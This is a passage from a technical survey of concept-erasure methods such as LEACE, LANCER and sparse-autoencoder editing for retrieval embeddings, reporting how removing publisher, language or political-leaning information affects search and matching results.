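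Mapping the embeddings into a richer space with a kernel, a function that measures similarity nonlinearly, and applying a linear eraser there is not enough to hide the attribute. As Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, a predictor that is nonlinear within that space can still find it.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of networks instead. The encoder e turns an embedding x into a new vector z = e(x). The decoder d receives z together with the attribute label c and tries to rebuild x. The training loss is

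average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c)

HSIC is a statistic that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two variables are independent, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises dependence. The decoder is given the label, so it can reconstruct the embedding well even if z omits the label. z keeps everything in the embedding except the attribute if the reconstruction is perfect and both z and the remaining content are independent of the attribute. Training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect reconstruction or make z independent of the attribute.

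On short biographies embedded by the language model BERT, the method reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to about 56%, close to chance. A profession classifier kept about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% under the two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method at the same level of erasure. Simai and colleagues state that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

Because z belongs to a new space, every query must go through the encoder too. The loss also does not train dot products in that space to reflect relevance. For example, a decoder could rebuild x equally well from a stretched copy of z, but stretching would change the ranking.

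*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which avoids this problem by learning an orthogonal projection within the original space that makes the classes' distributions as similar as possible. However, the projection removes many dimensions. On the same kind of biographies, it kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A gender probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

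### Transforming documents, queries or both

A team can transform the index alone, which adds no work when a user searches, or transform each query as well. For the mean-difference method and INLP, the choice makes no difference to dot products. Both use an orthogonal projection, a matrix that equals its own transpose (PᵀP = P), so

(Pq)·(Pd) = q·(PᵀPd) = q·(Pd).

Adding the constant b shifts all of a query's scores equally. In the two-outlet example, LEACE's projection happens to be orthogonal, and the last two columns of the table differ by 0.35 in every row.

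In general, LEACE's projection P is oblique, meaning that it moves points at a slant and PᵀP does not equal P. Transforming only the documents can therefore give different scores from transforming the query as well. In the example with four documents, LEACE moves the two on topic 1 to (1, 1) and the two on topic −1 to (−1, −1). A query that leans weakly towards topic 1, with a topic value of 0.4 and a source marker of −1, has the embedding (0.4, −0.6). If the team transforms only the documents, those on topic 1 score −0.2 and the others score 0.2, so the wrong documents rank first. If it also transforms the query, the query becomes (0.4, 0.4) and the scores are 0.8 for topic 1 and −0.8 for topic −1.

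The error comes from the query's own source marker. LEACE replaced the marker in the document embeddings with a copy of the topic, but an untransformed query still has its marker in that position. In the model of an embedding as a sum of parts, the error is the product a₀·t₁, which makes the style of the query favour documents on certain topics.

With LEACE, transforming both document and query embeddings is the safer default. It isn't a complete solution, because the eraser was fitted on documents, and Fan and colleagues suggest that short queries may respond differently. The team could instead use an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions as LEACE. This changes the embeddings more, but the team doesn't have to transform queries. Saillenfest and Lemberger use this projection as a first stage before their own method.

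Cosine similarity complicates both cases because it divides each score by the length of the document's embedding, so the shift from b can differ between documents. In the two-outlet example, with the query (1, 2) and LEACE applied only to the stories, tax stories are at (1, 0.5) and others at (0, 0.5). Their dot products with the query are 2 and 1, but their cosines are 0.80 and 0.89, so the off-topic stories rank first. Transforming the query too gives cosines of 1.00 and 0.45. Without a constant, an orthogonal projection again gives the same ranking whether or not the query is transformed, because transforming the query only multiplies all its scores by the same number.

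Rescaling can also bring back a source advantage that the eraser removed. In the example, source A's documents are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and source B's are at (1, 0). The query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with every document, but its cosine similarity is 1 with B's documents and 0.71 with A's. A team that uses cosine similarity should therefore run its checks on the rescaled vectors.

### Many small classes

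Erasing an attribute with C classes requires removing at most C − 1 dimensions. The overall mean is the average of the class means, weighted by class size, so once C − 1 class means equal the overall mean, the last one must as well. For texts in three languages, erasing language from a 1,024-dimensional embedding removes two dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

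The loss of information becomes serious when there are hundreds of publishers. If the differences between 400 publishers' mean embeddings span all 384 dimensions, the only matrix that makes the means equal is the zero matrix, which maps every document to the same point.

Small classes make the eraser remove topic information, even when there are fewer of them. An outlet's mean should reflect its style, but the mean of three articles mostly reflects their topics. If an outlet has only one article in the sample, its mean is that article, so the eraser moves the article to the average of the whole sample and deletes everything that distinguished it.

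Fan and colleagues met this limit with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles each. Erasing the outlet did not improve retrieval. They suggest first merging similar outlets into broader classes, such as local and national newspapers. Erasing the class removes only what its outlets have in common, so an outlet can keep an advantage over others in its class.

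### Unrepresentative samples

An eraser equalises the class means in the sample, so a skewed sample can make it introduce bias into the index. Suppose outlets A and B still split their stories evenly between tax and other subjects, but the sample contains three tax stories and one other story from A, and one tax story and three others from B. LEACE will then remove part of the topic along with the outlet. It still sets every marker to 0.5, but it also subtracts 0.25 from the topic value of each A story and adds 0.25 to that of each B story. For the query (1, 1.2), A's tax stories now score 1.35 and B's score 1.85. The original advantage for A has become an advantage for B, although a linear probe on the sample would not detect the outlet.

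If every document has a label, the simplest protection is to fit the eraser on the entire index. LEACE needs only means and covariances, which a program can compute in one pass without holding all the embeddings in memory. If some documents lack labels, the team should fit the eraser on a random sample from the index. Using an eraser fitted on another collection is riskier than it may appear. Fan and colleagues applied erasers fitted on political or legal texts to other legal and news benchmarks and found no loss in average nDCG@10, but this doesn't show that the erasers removed any source effect there.

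Even an eraser fitted on a representative sample guarantees equal means only for the collection as a whole. Two outlets can have equal average scores over all their stories but unequal averages over their tax stories, which are the ones that compete for a tax query. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same problem in biographies, where gender can be unrecoverable across the whole set but recoverable among nurses alone. To address this in INLP, they trained each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. A search team could do the same with topics.

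### Checking the fitted eraser

LEACE guarantees that a linear probe trained on the fitting sample will not detect the erased information, so the check needs new documents. The team should transform embeddings that were not used in fitting, train a new linear probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe does better than chance, the fitting sample was probably too small or unlike the rest of the index. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has over 500,000 variances and covariances to estimate, so a few hundred documents are not enough.

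A probe can still beat chance after successful erasure, however, because linear guardedness concerns the losses used to train classifiers, not the share of correct answers. Suppose that, along some direction, three documents from source A have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three from B have 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so the source is guarded. But a rule that assigns negative values to A and positive values to B classifies four of the six documents correctly. It helps to report the probe's loss with its accuracy or AUC, and to compare the class means.

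## Matching news and legal documents across sources

The clearest evidence that erasure can improve retrieval comes from a task where the query is itself a document. Given one publisher's summary of a court case, the retriever has to find another publisher's summary of the same case. It must rank that summary above all the first publisher's other summaries, which share the query's house style.

Fan and colleagues built collections of this kind, used LEACE to erase publisher or language information from the embeddings, and counted how often the right document ranked first. They tested ten retrievers, ranging from MiniLM, an English model with 23 million parameters, to multilingual-E5-large, which has 560 million.

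### Finding another account of the same case or event

One collection contains summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis (a commercial legal database), Oyez (a free online archive of the Court's cases) and Wikipedia. Another contains summaries of leading Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German, French and Italian. The last has 444 pairs of news articles about similar events, with one article in English and the other in Spanish, German or Chinese.

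For the court summaries, the team combined summaries from two publishers or in two languages at a time. Each mixture had between 780 and 1,024 matched pairs, plus roughly 1,500 to 2,100 summaries without a counterpart, which served only as incorrect candidates. The team fitted an eraser to the whole mixture, applied it to every embedding, and used each document in a matched pair as a query. Each query has only one correct answer, so Recall@1 is the share of queries that ranked it first. The table shows this share before and after erasure for three of the retrievers.

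| Mixture | MiniLM | Multilingual-E5-base | Multilingual-E5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.188 → 0.341 | 0.209 → 0.381 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.651 → 0.693 | 0.575 → 0.758 | 0.636 → 0.791 |
| Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.623 → 0.747 | 0.371 → 0.737 | 0.489 → 0.792 |
| Swiss, German and French | 0.008 → 0.030 | 0.178 → 0.748 | 0.300 → 0.852 |
| Swiss, German and Italian | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.124 → 0.749 | 0.175 → 0.826 |
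| Swiss, French and Italian | 0.040 → 0.260 | 0.821 → 0.979 | 0.831 → 0.983 |
| News, English and other languages | 0.150 → 0.277 | 0.466 → 0.601 | 0.436 → 0.592 |

Recall@1 rose in all 70 combinations of retriever and mixture. The largest gains were on the Swiss summaries, which have the same content in each language, so a query and its answer differ in little except language. French and Italian are closely related, and the multilingual retrievers already matched them well.

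Erasure can remove a signal that hides a match, but it can't compensate for a model that handles German poorly. MiniLM found the Italian version of a German summary for 0.3% of queries before erasure and 2.3% after.

Each publisher writes its own summaries of Supreme Court cases, so erasing publisher information from the embeddings leaves real differences in content. Even after erasure, E5-base failed to rank the right document first for about two thirds of the queries on LexisNexis and Wikipedia. The summaries that changed most were short ones that gave the ruling but few facts, such as Wikipedia's entry on the double jeopardy case *Benton v. Maryland*. Longer summaries with facts, quotations and later consequences changed least, probably because short, formulaic texts have less content to outweigh their style.

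Source information can also distort comparisons between retrievers. On LexisNexis and Wikipedia, the small MiniLM did better than both E5 models before erasure and worse than both afterwards. A team choosing a retriever for a mixed collection should therefore compare the candidates with and without erasure.

### What the matching score leaves out

In these tests, the correct answer always comes from the other source, so Recall@1 is the same as cross-source Recall@1. Any document from the query's own source is a wrong answer, so ranking these documents lower can only help. The tests therefore can't measure whether erasure harms searches whose best answer comes from the query's own source.

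Fan and colleagues also did not compare erasure with a simpler remedy, filtering by source. A user who has a LexisNexis summary and wants the Wikipedia one could restrict the search to Wikipedia, which would remove every competing LexisNexis document. Erasure should be more useful when the relevant documents could come from any source, but checking that would need a different test.

The score also does not measure whether a search treats publishers fairly, because it averages over queries from both sources and can hide a disadvantage to one of them. The study shows that retrieval became more accurate across sources, which is a good reason to use erasure. However, it does not report how much exposure each publisher received, so it does not show that the ranking became fairer to them.

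The gains don't depend on testing erasers on the same documents used to fit them. The team did this at first, but it fitted the erasers using only source labels, not information about which documents belonged together. Kiepura and colleagues later fitted erasers on about half of each court collection and took their queries from the other half. With multilingual-E5-small, Recall@1 still rose from 0.230 to 0.370 on LexisNexis and Wikipedia and from 0.054 to 0.649 on German and Italian.

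### Grouping policy texts by topic

Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasure helps group documents by topic. They took summaries of congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles from the Comparative Agendas Project, which assigns policy documents to 21 major topics, such as education. They sorted the embeddings into 21 groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their group.

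Before erasure, many groups consisted mostly of one type of document. Erasing the source raised purity for all ten retrievers in all four mixtures of sources. For bills and newspapers, it rose from 0.346 to 0.507 with MiniLM and from 0.224 to 0.373 with E5-large. For executive orders and newspapers, purity rose from 0.332 to 0.524 with MXB-large but only from 0.289 to 0.290 with E5-small.

Clustering provides a useful check on the matching results, although it doesn't rank documents. Purity measures how well the clusters group documents by topic, regardless of source, so the improvement cannot come just from pushing same-source documents apart.

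These collections suit erasure because source and content are only weakly related in them. Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt the policy collection with at most 64 documents per topic from each source, which gives bills and newspapers nearly the same mix of topics. The Supreme Court publishers all summarise decisions of the same court. In less balanced collections, erasing the source would remove more of the content. Kiepura and colleagues say they did not study how correlations between source and content affect the results.

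### Why some collections gain more than others

Erasure should help most when much of the variation between embeddings comes from their source. Fan and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, in which the first component is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. For the German and French court summaries, this component separated the two languages almost perfectly.

Suppose an embedding is a sum of parts, and the part that encodes the source is b for one source and −b for another, equally common one. Documents from the query's own source then score 2‖b‖² higher than otherwise identical documents from the other source, and the source contributes ‖b‖² to the total variance. If the total variance is 0.5 and the first component, which accounts for 20% of it, reflects only the source, then ‖b‖² is 0.1 and the advantage is 0.2, which is large when scores cannot exceed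 1.

Across the matching tests, the first component's share of the variance correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. This supports the explanation, but percentage improvements exaggerate gains from a low baseline. E5-large improved by 372% on German and Italian and by 18% on French and Italian, where it had little room to improve. MiniLM improved by over 600% on German and Italian, but its Recall@1 remained close to zero.

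The first component also does not always reflect the source. On LexisNexis and Wikipedia, deleting it from E5-base embeddings worked nearly as well as LEACE or better, with Recall@1 of 0.344 compared with 0.341 for LEACE. With MiniLM, deleting it left Recall@1 at 0.231, while LEACE raised it to 0.313. A team with source labels can avoid this ambiguity by calculating what share of the total variance comes from differences between the sources' mean embeddings.

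### Unrelated benchmarks

An organisation may want to use the same erased embeddings for other searches. Fan and colleagues fitted erasers on two mixtures of documents, bills with newspapers and LexisNexis with Wikipedia, then applied them to unrelated benchmarks and found no loss in average nDCG@10. They tested the erasers with MiniLM and an English E5 model on five legal search tasks, three news search tasks and eight tests of whether similarity scores agree with human judgments.

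No search score fell by more than 0.009, and the largest gain was 0.021, for MiniLM with the legal eraser on a search for past court cases. Scores on the similarity tests were just as stable.

This stability makes sense because, with two sources, LEACE removes only one dimension out of hundreds. If a benchmark's documents all have much the same format, they probably have similar values along the removed direction, so the eraser shifts them all by about the same amount and hardly changes their order. The result is reassuring about side effects, but it comes from two-source erasers and may not apply to one that removes dozens of dimensions.

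The team also tried erasing language information from the embeddings of a stronger multilingual retriever, E5-large-instruct, on 28 tasks of matching sentences with their translations. The score changed by less than 0.01 on 15 tasks and never fell by more than 0.01. The best result was a rise from 0.283 to 0.500. Large gains seem to depend on how much language interfered with matching before it was erased.

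### News articles from dozens of outlets

The most important result for news search is that erasing outlet information from the embeddings did not improve retrieval for English articles from dozens of outlets. Fan and colleagues mention this among their limitations but give no figures, so the size of any change is unknown.

The English articles come from the same dataset as the multilingual pairs, on which erasing language information had worked. The language classes were much larger than the outlet classes, so their averages contained less topic information. Averaging n unrelated articles reduces the variance in content to roughly 1/n of a single article's, which is 1% for an outlet with 100 articles and 25% for an outlet with four.

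Another possible reason is that the styles of English-language outlets differ too little to affect the matching, so there was nothing to gain. The published result does not show which explanation is right. A team could find out by comparing cross-outlet and same-outlet Recall@k before erasing anything. If cross-outlet Recall@k is no lower, erasing outlet information is unlikely to help.

The successful tests on news and legal documents involved only two to four sources or languages. A news search engine may index thousands of outlets, most of them small, and there is no evidence yet that erasing the outlet improves retrieval in such a collection. A team could merge similar outlets, or give only the biggest ones their own class and group the rest together, although the second option would not remove differences among the small outlets.

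### Erasing a source without labels

The source label is sometimes missing, for example when someone merges several datasets without recording where each text came from. Fan and colleagues tried replacing the labels with automatically generated features, but this did not improve retrieval. Kiepura and colleagues studied the problem in more detail with three methods that use only the embeddings.

The simplest method deletes the first principal component, on the assumption that it reflects the source or language.

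The clustering method runs k-means on the embeddings several times, with between two and eight groups. It keeps the grouping with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer documents are to their own group than to the nearest other one. It then fits LEACE using the group numbers as source labels. If the groups match the true sources, the eraser is identical to one fitted with real labels.

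The most elaborate method trains a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions in a large dictionary. For the two smaller retrievers in the main tests, the dictionary had 3,072 directions, of which at most 32 were active for any document. The method selects the 32 directions whose activity is most informative about the k-means groups. It then measures every embedding along those directions and uses LEACE to remove all linear information about those measurements. This deletes 32 dimensions, compared with two when erasing three known sources.

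Kiepura and colleagues tested the methods on documents they had not used for fitting. The table gives Recall@10, with the first four rows for multilingual-E5-small.

| Collection | Unaltered | First component deleted | k-means labels | Sparse autoencoder | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries | 0.492 | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.916 | 0.969 |
| Swiss federal laws | 0.784 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.981 |
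| Multilingual news | 0.597 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Supreme Court summaries | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.787 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
| Supreme Court summaries, MiniLM | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.749 |

On the two Swiss collections, the k-means groups matched the languages so well that the eraser performed as if it had the true labels. Deleting one principal component worked less well on the court summaries because it takes two directions to separate three languages. The first two components contained 99% of the linear information about language, and deleting both raised Recall@10 to 0.968, almost the same as with true labels.

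The methods did much worse with MiniLM on the Supreme Court summaries. After erasure with k-means labels, a linear probe could still identify the publisher with an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.611 after erasure with true labels. The first two components contained only 27% of the linear information about the publisher, against 87% for E5-small. The k-means groups from MiniLM also barely matched the publishers, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.74 for E5-small. The MiniLM groups may have followed the subjects of the cases instead, since MiniLM encodes the publisher less prominently.

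MiniLM was not unusual in this respect. When Kiepura and colleagues repeated the test on LexisNexis and Oyez with ten retrievers, the k-means groups matched the publishers reasonably well only for the three E5 models. Erasure with k-means labels raised Recall@10 by 0.12 to 0.16 for those three. It barely changed Recall@10 for the other seven, whose groups did not match the publishers well (−0.010 to +0.003).

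A team without labels can't tell from the embeddings alone whether its groups correspond to sources or subjects, because either can form clear groups with a good silhouette score. Labeling a few hundred documents by hand would help. That is too few to fit a reliable eraser, but enough to check whether the groups match the sources.

Making the source harder to predict did not always make the embeddings more useful. On the policy texts, the autoencoder method reduced the linear probe's AUC to 0.713, compared with 0.879 for k-means labels, but its topic purity was also lower (0.263 compared with 0.320). On the Swiss summaries, retrieval was nearly perfect after erasure with true labels, even though a nonlinear probe could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.923.

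### The cost of deleting more dimensions

The autoencoder method's main disadvantage is how much it deletes. Kiepura and colleagues applied the fitted erasers, unchanged, to the five legal search tasks that Fan and colleagues had used. Erasers that deleted only a few dimensions generally had little effect. The autoencoder method reduced average nDCG@10 by 0.007 to 0.020, depending on the retriever and the collection used for fitting. Deleting enough principal components (usually about 20) to change the original embeddings by the same amount reduced it similarly, by 0.006 to 0.017.

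These losses are small, but accepting them brings little benefit when an eraser that removes fewer dimensions is enough. On the Swiss court summaries, deleting two components gave a Recall@10 of 0.968, while deleting 22 or 23 gave 0.882. If an eraser has to remove many dimensions, its effect on other searches needs testing.

The two studies disagree about how much deleting the first component hurts retrieval. On the legal benchmarks, Fan and colleagues found that it cut MiniLM's score from 0.656 to as low as 0.018 on questions about consumer contracts, and from 0.864 to as low as 0.012 on corporate lobbying. Kiepura and colleagues found only small effects, although they also used MiniLM and fitted on similar policy and Supreme Court texts. Deleting one direction changes a dot product only by the product of the query's and the document's values along it, which is unlikely to reorder nearly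 every result. The drop therefore probably came from some detail of how Fan and colleagues ran the comparison, and it is weak evidence against deleting a single component. LEACE is still the better choice when labels are available.

### Court, jurisdiction and legal category

No published test appears to have erased a document's court, jurisdiction or legal category and then measured the effect on search results. The legal experiments above erased only the publisher or the language. They also can't show what happens to information about the court, because each collection covers a single court.

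If publishers in a larger legal database specialise by jurisdiction, erasing the publisher could damage searches that depend on jurisdiction. Suppose publishers A and B have the same number of decisions. A's are 80% from Texas and 20% from New York, and B's are the reverse. Each embedding has one number for the publisher and one for jurisdiction, which is 1 for Texas and 0 for New York. LEACE makes the publishers' means equal by subtracting 0.3 from the jurisdiction value of each of A's decisions and adding 0.3 to each of B's. For a query about Texas law, the scores are now 1.3 for B's Texas decisions, 0.7 for A's Texas decisions, 0.3 for B's New York decisions and −0.3 for A's New York decisions.

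Texas decisions still come first, but B's now outrank A's, although their jurisdiction values were equal before erasure. If the shares were 99% and 1%, A's Texas decisions would score 0.51 and B's New York decisions 0.49, so even a little noise could put the wrong state first. Fitting the eraser on the whole database does not prevent this. A legal search team should therefore check how the courts are distributed among publishers before erasing the publisher, and apply jurisdiction as a separate filter.

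### An outlet's political leaning

It also appears that no one has tested how erasing an outlet's political leaning from a search index affects the rankings. The closest studies concern news recommenders, which suggest articles based on what a person has read rather than on a query.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical and Disentangling Interest Learning Framework*, trained a network to split each article's embedding into two parts. A classifier should be able to predict the article's political leaning (left, right or neither) from the first part but not the second, and the two parts together should reproduce the original embedding. The recommender learns a reader's interests from the second part, after a similar step removes information about whether the story is true. Wang and colleagues report more accurate and less biased recommendations on two datasets. Their method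 is nonlinear and part of a larger system, so these results don't show how LEACE would affect search rankings.

An earlier paper, *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation* (2022), describes recommendation models that give less weight to politically charged terms used across many topics, such as "radical left", and more to words specific to one topic. This weighting made recommendations more accurate for simulated readers who were conservative on some topics and liberal on others.

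Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, object that removing political leaning from the embeddings can still leave recommendations one-sided, because outlets on one side may cover a topic much more than outlets on the other. If left-leaning outlets publish 80% of the articles on a subject, a system that ignores leaning will give them about 80% of its recommendations on average. The same objection applies to search, so erasure doesn't give readers equal exposure to both sides. Earl and colleagues instead keep the information about leaning and use it to find articles that readers with different views like. In simulations, the variety of leanings in their recommendations averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for a standard method.

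The political leaning labels come from ratings of whole outlets, so every article from an outlet has the same label. Erasing this label is the same as sorting outlets into a few political groups and erasing the group. If the groups are left, centre and right, erasure would remove at most two dimensions, and each group would have many articles.

The dataset that Earl and colleagues used could help explain the earlier failure with English news. It has 40,000 articles from 41 outlets, or nearly 1,000 per outlet on average, and each article has topic labels. Erasing outlet information would remove at most 40 dimensions. If this improved topic matching across outlets, the small number of articles per outlet in the earlier dataset would be the more likely cause.

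## Short queries: language and machine-written text

The tests on court summaries and news used whole documents as queries, but most people search with a few words. *DATA, NOT MODEL* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used 14 test collections in which the average query length ranges from 3 to 20 words and the average length of a human-written passage from 53 to 221. There are several reasons to expect erasure to behave differently with short queries, all based on how retrievers calculate scores rather than on an experiment that varied query length.

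### How a short query changes the problem

A court summary used as a query carries its publisher's style, so documents from the same publisher get a bonus through the product a₀·a₁. A six-word question has a language, but it has no publisher and is too short to show much of a house style. With short queries, documents in the same language should therefore still get a bonus, but the bonus for matching publisher or machine authorship should mostly disappear. Publisher and machine authorship can still affect the ranking if documents from one publisher, or machine-written documents, get a bonus for nearly every query.

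A question also shares less content with its answer than two summaries of the same case share with each other, so the right document probably outscores the others by less. A language bonus of 0.1 can overturn a lead of 0.05 but not one of 0.3. Erasure therefore has more mistakes to correct, but any content it loses also does more harm to the ranking.

Teams fit the eraser on documents, so it may work poorly on queries. The direction that separates French questions from German ones may not exactly match the one that separates French documents from German ones, so a transformed query can keep some trace of its language. LEACE gives documents in every language the same average score for any query vector, so the trace doesn't favour any language on average, but it can still favour documents on certain topics through a₀·t₁.

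The best answer to a question can come from any source, including the one the query came from. Ranking documents from that source lower can therefore make search results worse, which could not happen in the matching tests.

### LEACE in multilingual search

In *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied LEACE to three multilingual retrievers, mDPR, mContriever and LaBSE, which had been trained to recognise relevant passages using only English examples. Unlike mDPR, the other two had extra multilingual training before the English training: mContriever on unlabelled text in 29 languages, and LaBSE on millions of translation pairs.

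The searches covered two collections. LAReQA has parallel questions and answers in 11 languages, so each query has 11 relevant passages, one per language. CLEF has 133 English queries and 241,000 documents in French, German and Italian.

The table gives mean average precision over all queries, multiplied by 100. For each relevant document, average precision takes the share of results down to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query's two relevant documents rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. LANCER is the team's own method.

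| Retriever | LAReQA, unaltered | LAReQA, LEACE | LAReQA, LANCER | CLEF, unaltered | CLEF, LEACE | CLEF, LANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| mContriever | 31.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| LaBSE | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |

LEACE helped mDPR and mContriever a lot on LAReQA, where passages in the query's language compete with passages in ten others. On CLEF, the queries are in English and the documents are in French, German and Italian, so no document could benefit from sharing the query's language. LEACE could only even out differences among the three document languages, and only mContriever gained. mDPR got worse below the top ten results, since its nDCG@10 stayed at 34.6.

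LaBSE had less to gain from LEACE because its embeddings contain less information about language. A linear classifier choosing among 16 languages was right 82% of the time with LaBSE and 98% with the other two retrievers. Training on translation pairs had probably already removed much of the language signal, so LEACE deleted some content for little benefit.

### A training loss that penalises language

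LANCER retrains the retriever to push the covariance between its embeddings and the language labels toward zero, the same state LEACE reaches. Each training batch has two parts. The first contains English queries and passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions with relevance labels, and the retriever learns from these with the usual contrastive loss. The second contains 256 passages of ordinary web text, 16 in each of 16 languages, which need language labels but no translations or relevance labels.

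For every number in the embedding and every language, LANCER calculates the correlation between that number and a label that is 1 for passages in the language and 0 for the rest. The added loss is the average size of these correlations:

L = (1 / nk) × Σ |corr(Xᵢ, Zⱼ)|

where k is the length of the embedding and n is the number of languages. Suppose that, in one position of the embedding, two French passages have the values 3 and 1, and two German passages have 1 and −1. The correlation with the French label is 0.71. It falls to zero if training gives both languages the same average, even if the individual passages still differ. Huang and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the scale of embeddings varies widely. Correlation also prevents the network from lowering the loss just by shrinking its embeddings.

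LANCER gave the best result in every row of the table on both collections. It takes more work than LEACE, because a team has to retrain the retriever and re-embed the whole collection. It also doesn't remove all language information, since a nonlinear classifier could still identify the language.

Removing a same-language bonus can't explain all of the improvement. The MIRACL benchmark searches one language at a time, so a language bonus can't change the order of the documents. LANCER still raised average nDCG@10 on it from 41.8 to 47.5 for mDPR and from 37.8 to 50.1 for mContriever. Even English searches of English documents improved with mContriever, from 32.7 to 40.7. The training loss, or the extra multilingual text used with it, must also have improved the embeddings in some other way.

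### Switching off language features

LangSAE Editing, the method of Kim and colleagues, leaves the retriever unchanged. It edits finished embeddings with a sparse autoencoder in five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder. It expands each multilingual-E5-large embedding from 1,024 numbers to 262,144 units, keeps at most the 4,096 most active ones, and rebuilds the embedding from those. The training set had 96 million text segments, divided equally among ten languages.
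2. Count how often each unit is active in each language, using a separate set of texts.
3. Select the units that are active in at least 99.9% of the texts in some language. Some pass this threshold in one language only and others in several.
4. For each embedding, set to zero the units that passed only in that text's language, along with all the units that passed in several languages.
5. Rebuild the embedding from the remaining units and scale it to length 1.

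The method applies these edits to queries as well as documents, so, unlike LEACE, it needs to know the language of each query.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two collections of translated passages. Belebele has 488 passages in ten languages, and XQuAD has 240 in six. Every translation of the right passage counts as relevant. The table shows nDCG@20, averaged over the query languages.

| Treatment | Belebele | XQuAD |
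|---|---|---|
| Unaltered embeddings | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Strongest principal components removed | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Autoencoder, no units switched off | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder, language units switched off | 0.653 | 0.861 |

The third row is an important control because an autoencoder never rebuilds an embedding perfectly, and the small changes it makes could improve retrieval by themselves. In this test, those changes made almost no difference, so the gain came from switching off the units.

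For Chinese queries on Belebele, the method also reduced the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the first 20 results from 17.0 to 5.3. The number of relevant passages rose from 2.6 to 6.8, and the number of irrelevant passages in other languages rose from 0.4 to 7.9. Chinese passages still made up 40% of the irrelevant results, although only a tenth of the collection is in Chinese. Queries in other languages improved less. For Russian queries, nDCG@20 on Belebele rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

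Whether a user benefits depends on which languages they read. The score gives full credit for a Hindi translation even if the user reads only Chinese, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may need translations to use the new results.

There are also reasons to doubt that the method would work as well elsewhere:

- With jina-embeddings-v3, another multilingual retriever, nDCG@20 on Belebele rose by only 0.003. On XQuAD it rose from 0.741 to 0.756, but the autoencoder alone accounted for most of that, reaching 0.753.
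- The threshold is very sensitive. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced nDCG@20 on Belebele to 0.482, which is worse than no editing, and 99.5% reduced it to 0.087. A team would need its own test queries to choose a safe value.
- The autoencoder learned from segments of 250 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which are much longer than a typical query.

It is also unclear how much the removed units represent language. Removing only the units specific to one language lowered nDCG@20 on Belebele to 0.518, so the whole improvement depended on also removing units active in nearly all texts in several languages. Kim and colleagues plotted the edited embeddings and found that the languages overlapped more, but they report no probe measuring how much language information remained.

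They did not compare their method with LEACE either. On the Swiss court summaries, LEACE with true language labels did better than an eraser based on a sparse autoencoder. LEACE is also much simpler to fit, so it makes sense to try it first.

### How retrievers come to favour machine-written text

A same-source bonus can't explain the preference for machine-written text, because a short query contains little machine style for a retriever to match. Huang, Bi and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed LANCER, concluded that retrievers learn the preference from their relevance labels. They tested 13 retrievers on the 14 collections and measured the preference with ΔNDSR@5, which is negative when machine-written text has the larger share of the top five positions.

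The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, such as those in MS MARCO, favoured machine-written text in 69 of 70 combinations of retriever and collection. The three trained without relevance labels showed no consistent preference. Five general-purpose models also showed no consistent preference as a group, but individual models did. GTE favoured machine-written text in 13 of the 14 collections, and BCE favoured human-written text in 12.

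Comparing retrievers can't isolate the effect of relevance labels, because the retrievers differ in many other ways. The team therefore took the three that had been trained without such labels and trained them further on MS MARCO. Average ΔNDSR@5 went from 0.17 to −0.09 for SimCSE, from 0.02 to −0.07 for Contriever and from −0.02 to −0.11 for E5. The training also made them much better at search. For example, SimCSE's nDCG@5 on MS MARCO rose from 0.245 to 0.630.

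The explanation lies in how the relevant and irrelevant passages in the training data differ. People tend to mark well-edited passages as relevant, while the irrelevant ones also include forum posts, boilerplate and fragments of web pages. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages have lower perplexity than the rest, meaning that a language model can predict their words more easily. Machine-written passages also have lower perplexity than their human originals. Both differences are modest, at 0.21 and 0.27 standard deviations respectively.

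Contrastive training turns such a difference into part of the score. The score that minimises the loss is, apart from a constant for each query,

s(q, d) = log [ p(d | relevant to q) / p(d | irrelevant example for q) ]

If a document consists of content m and style a, this splits into two terms:

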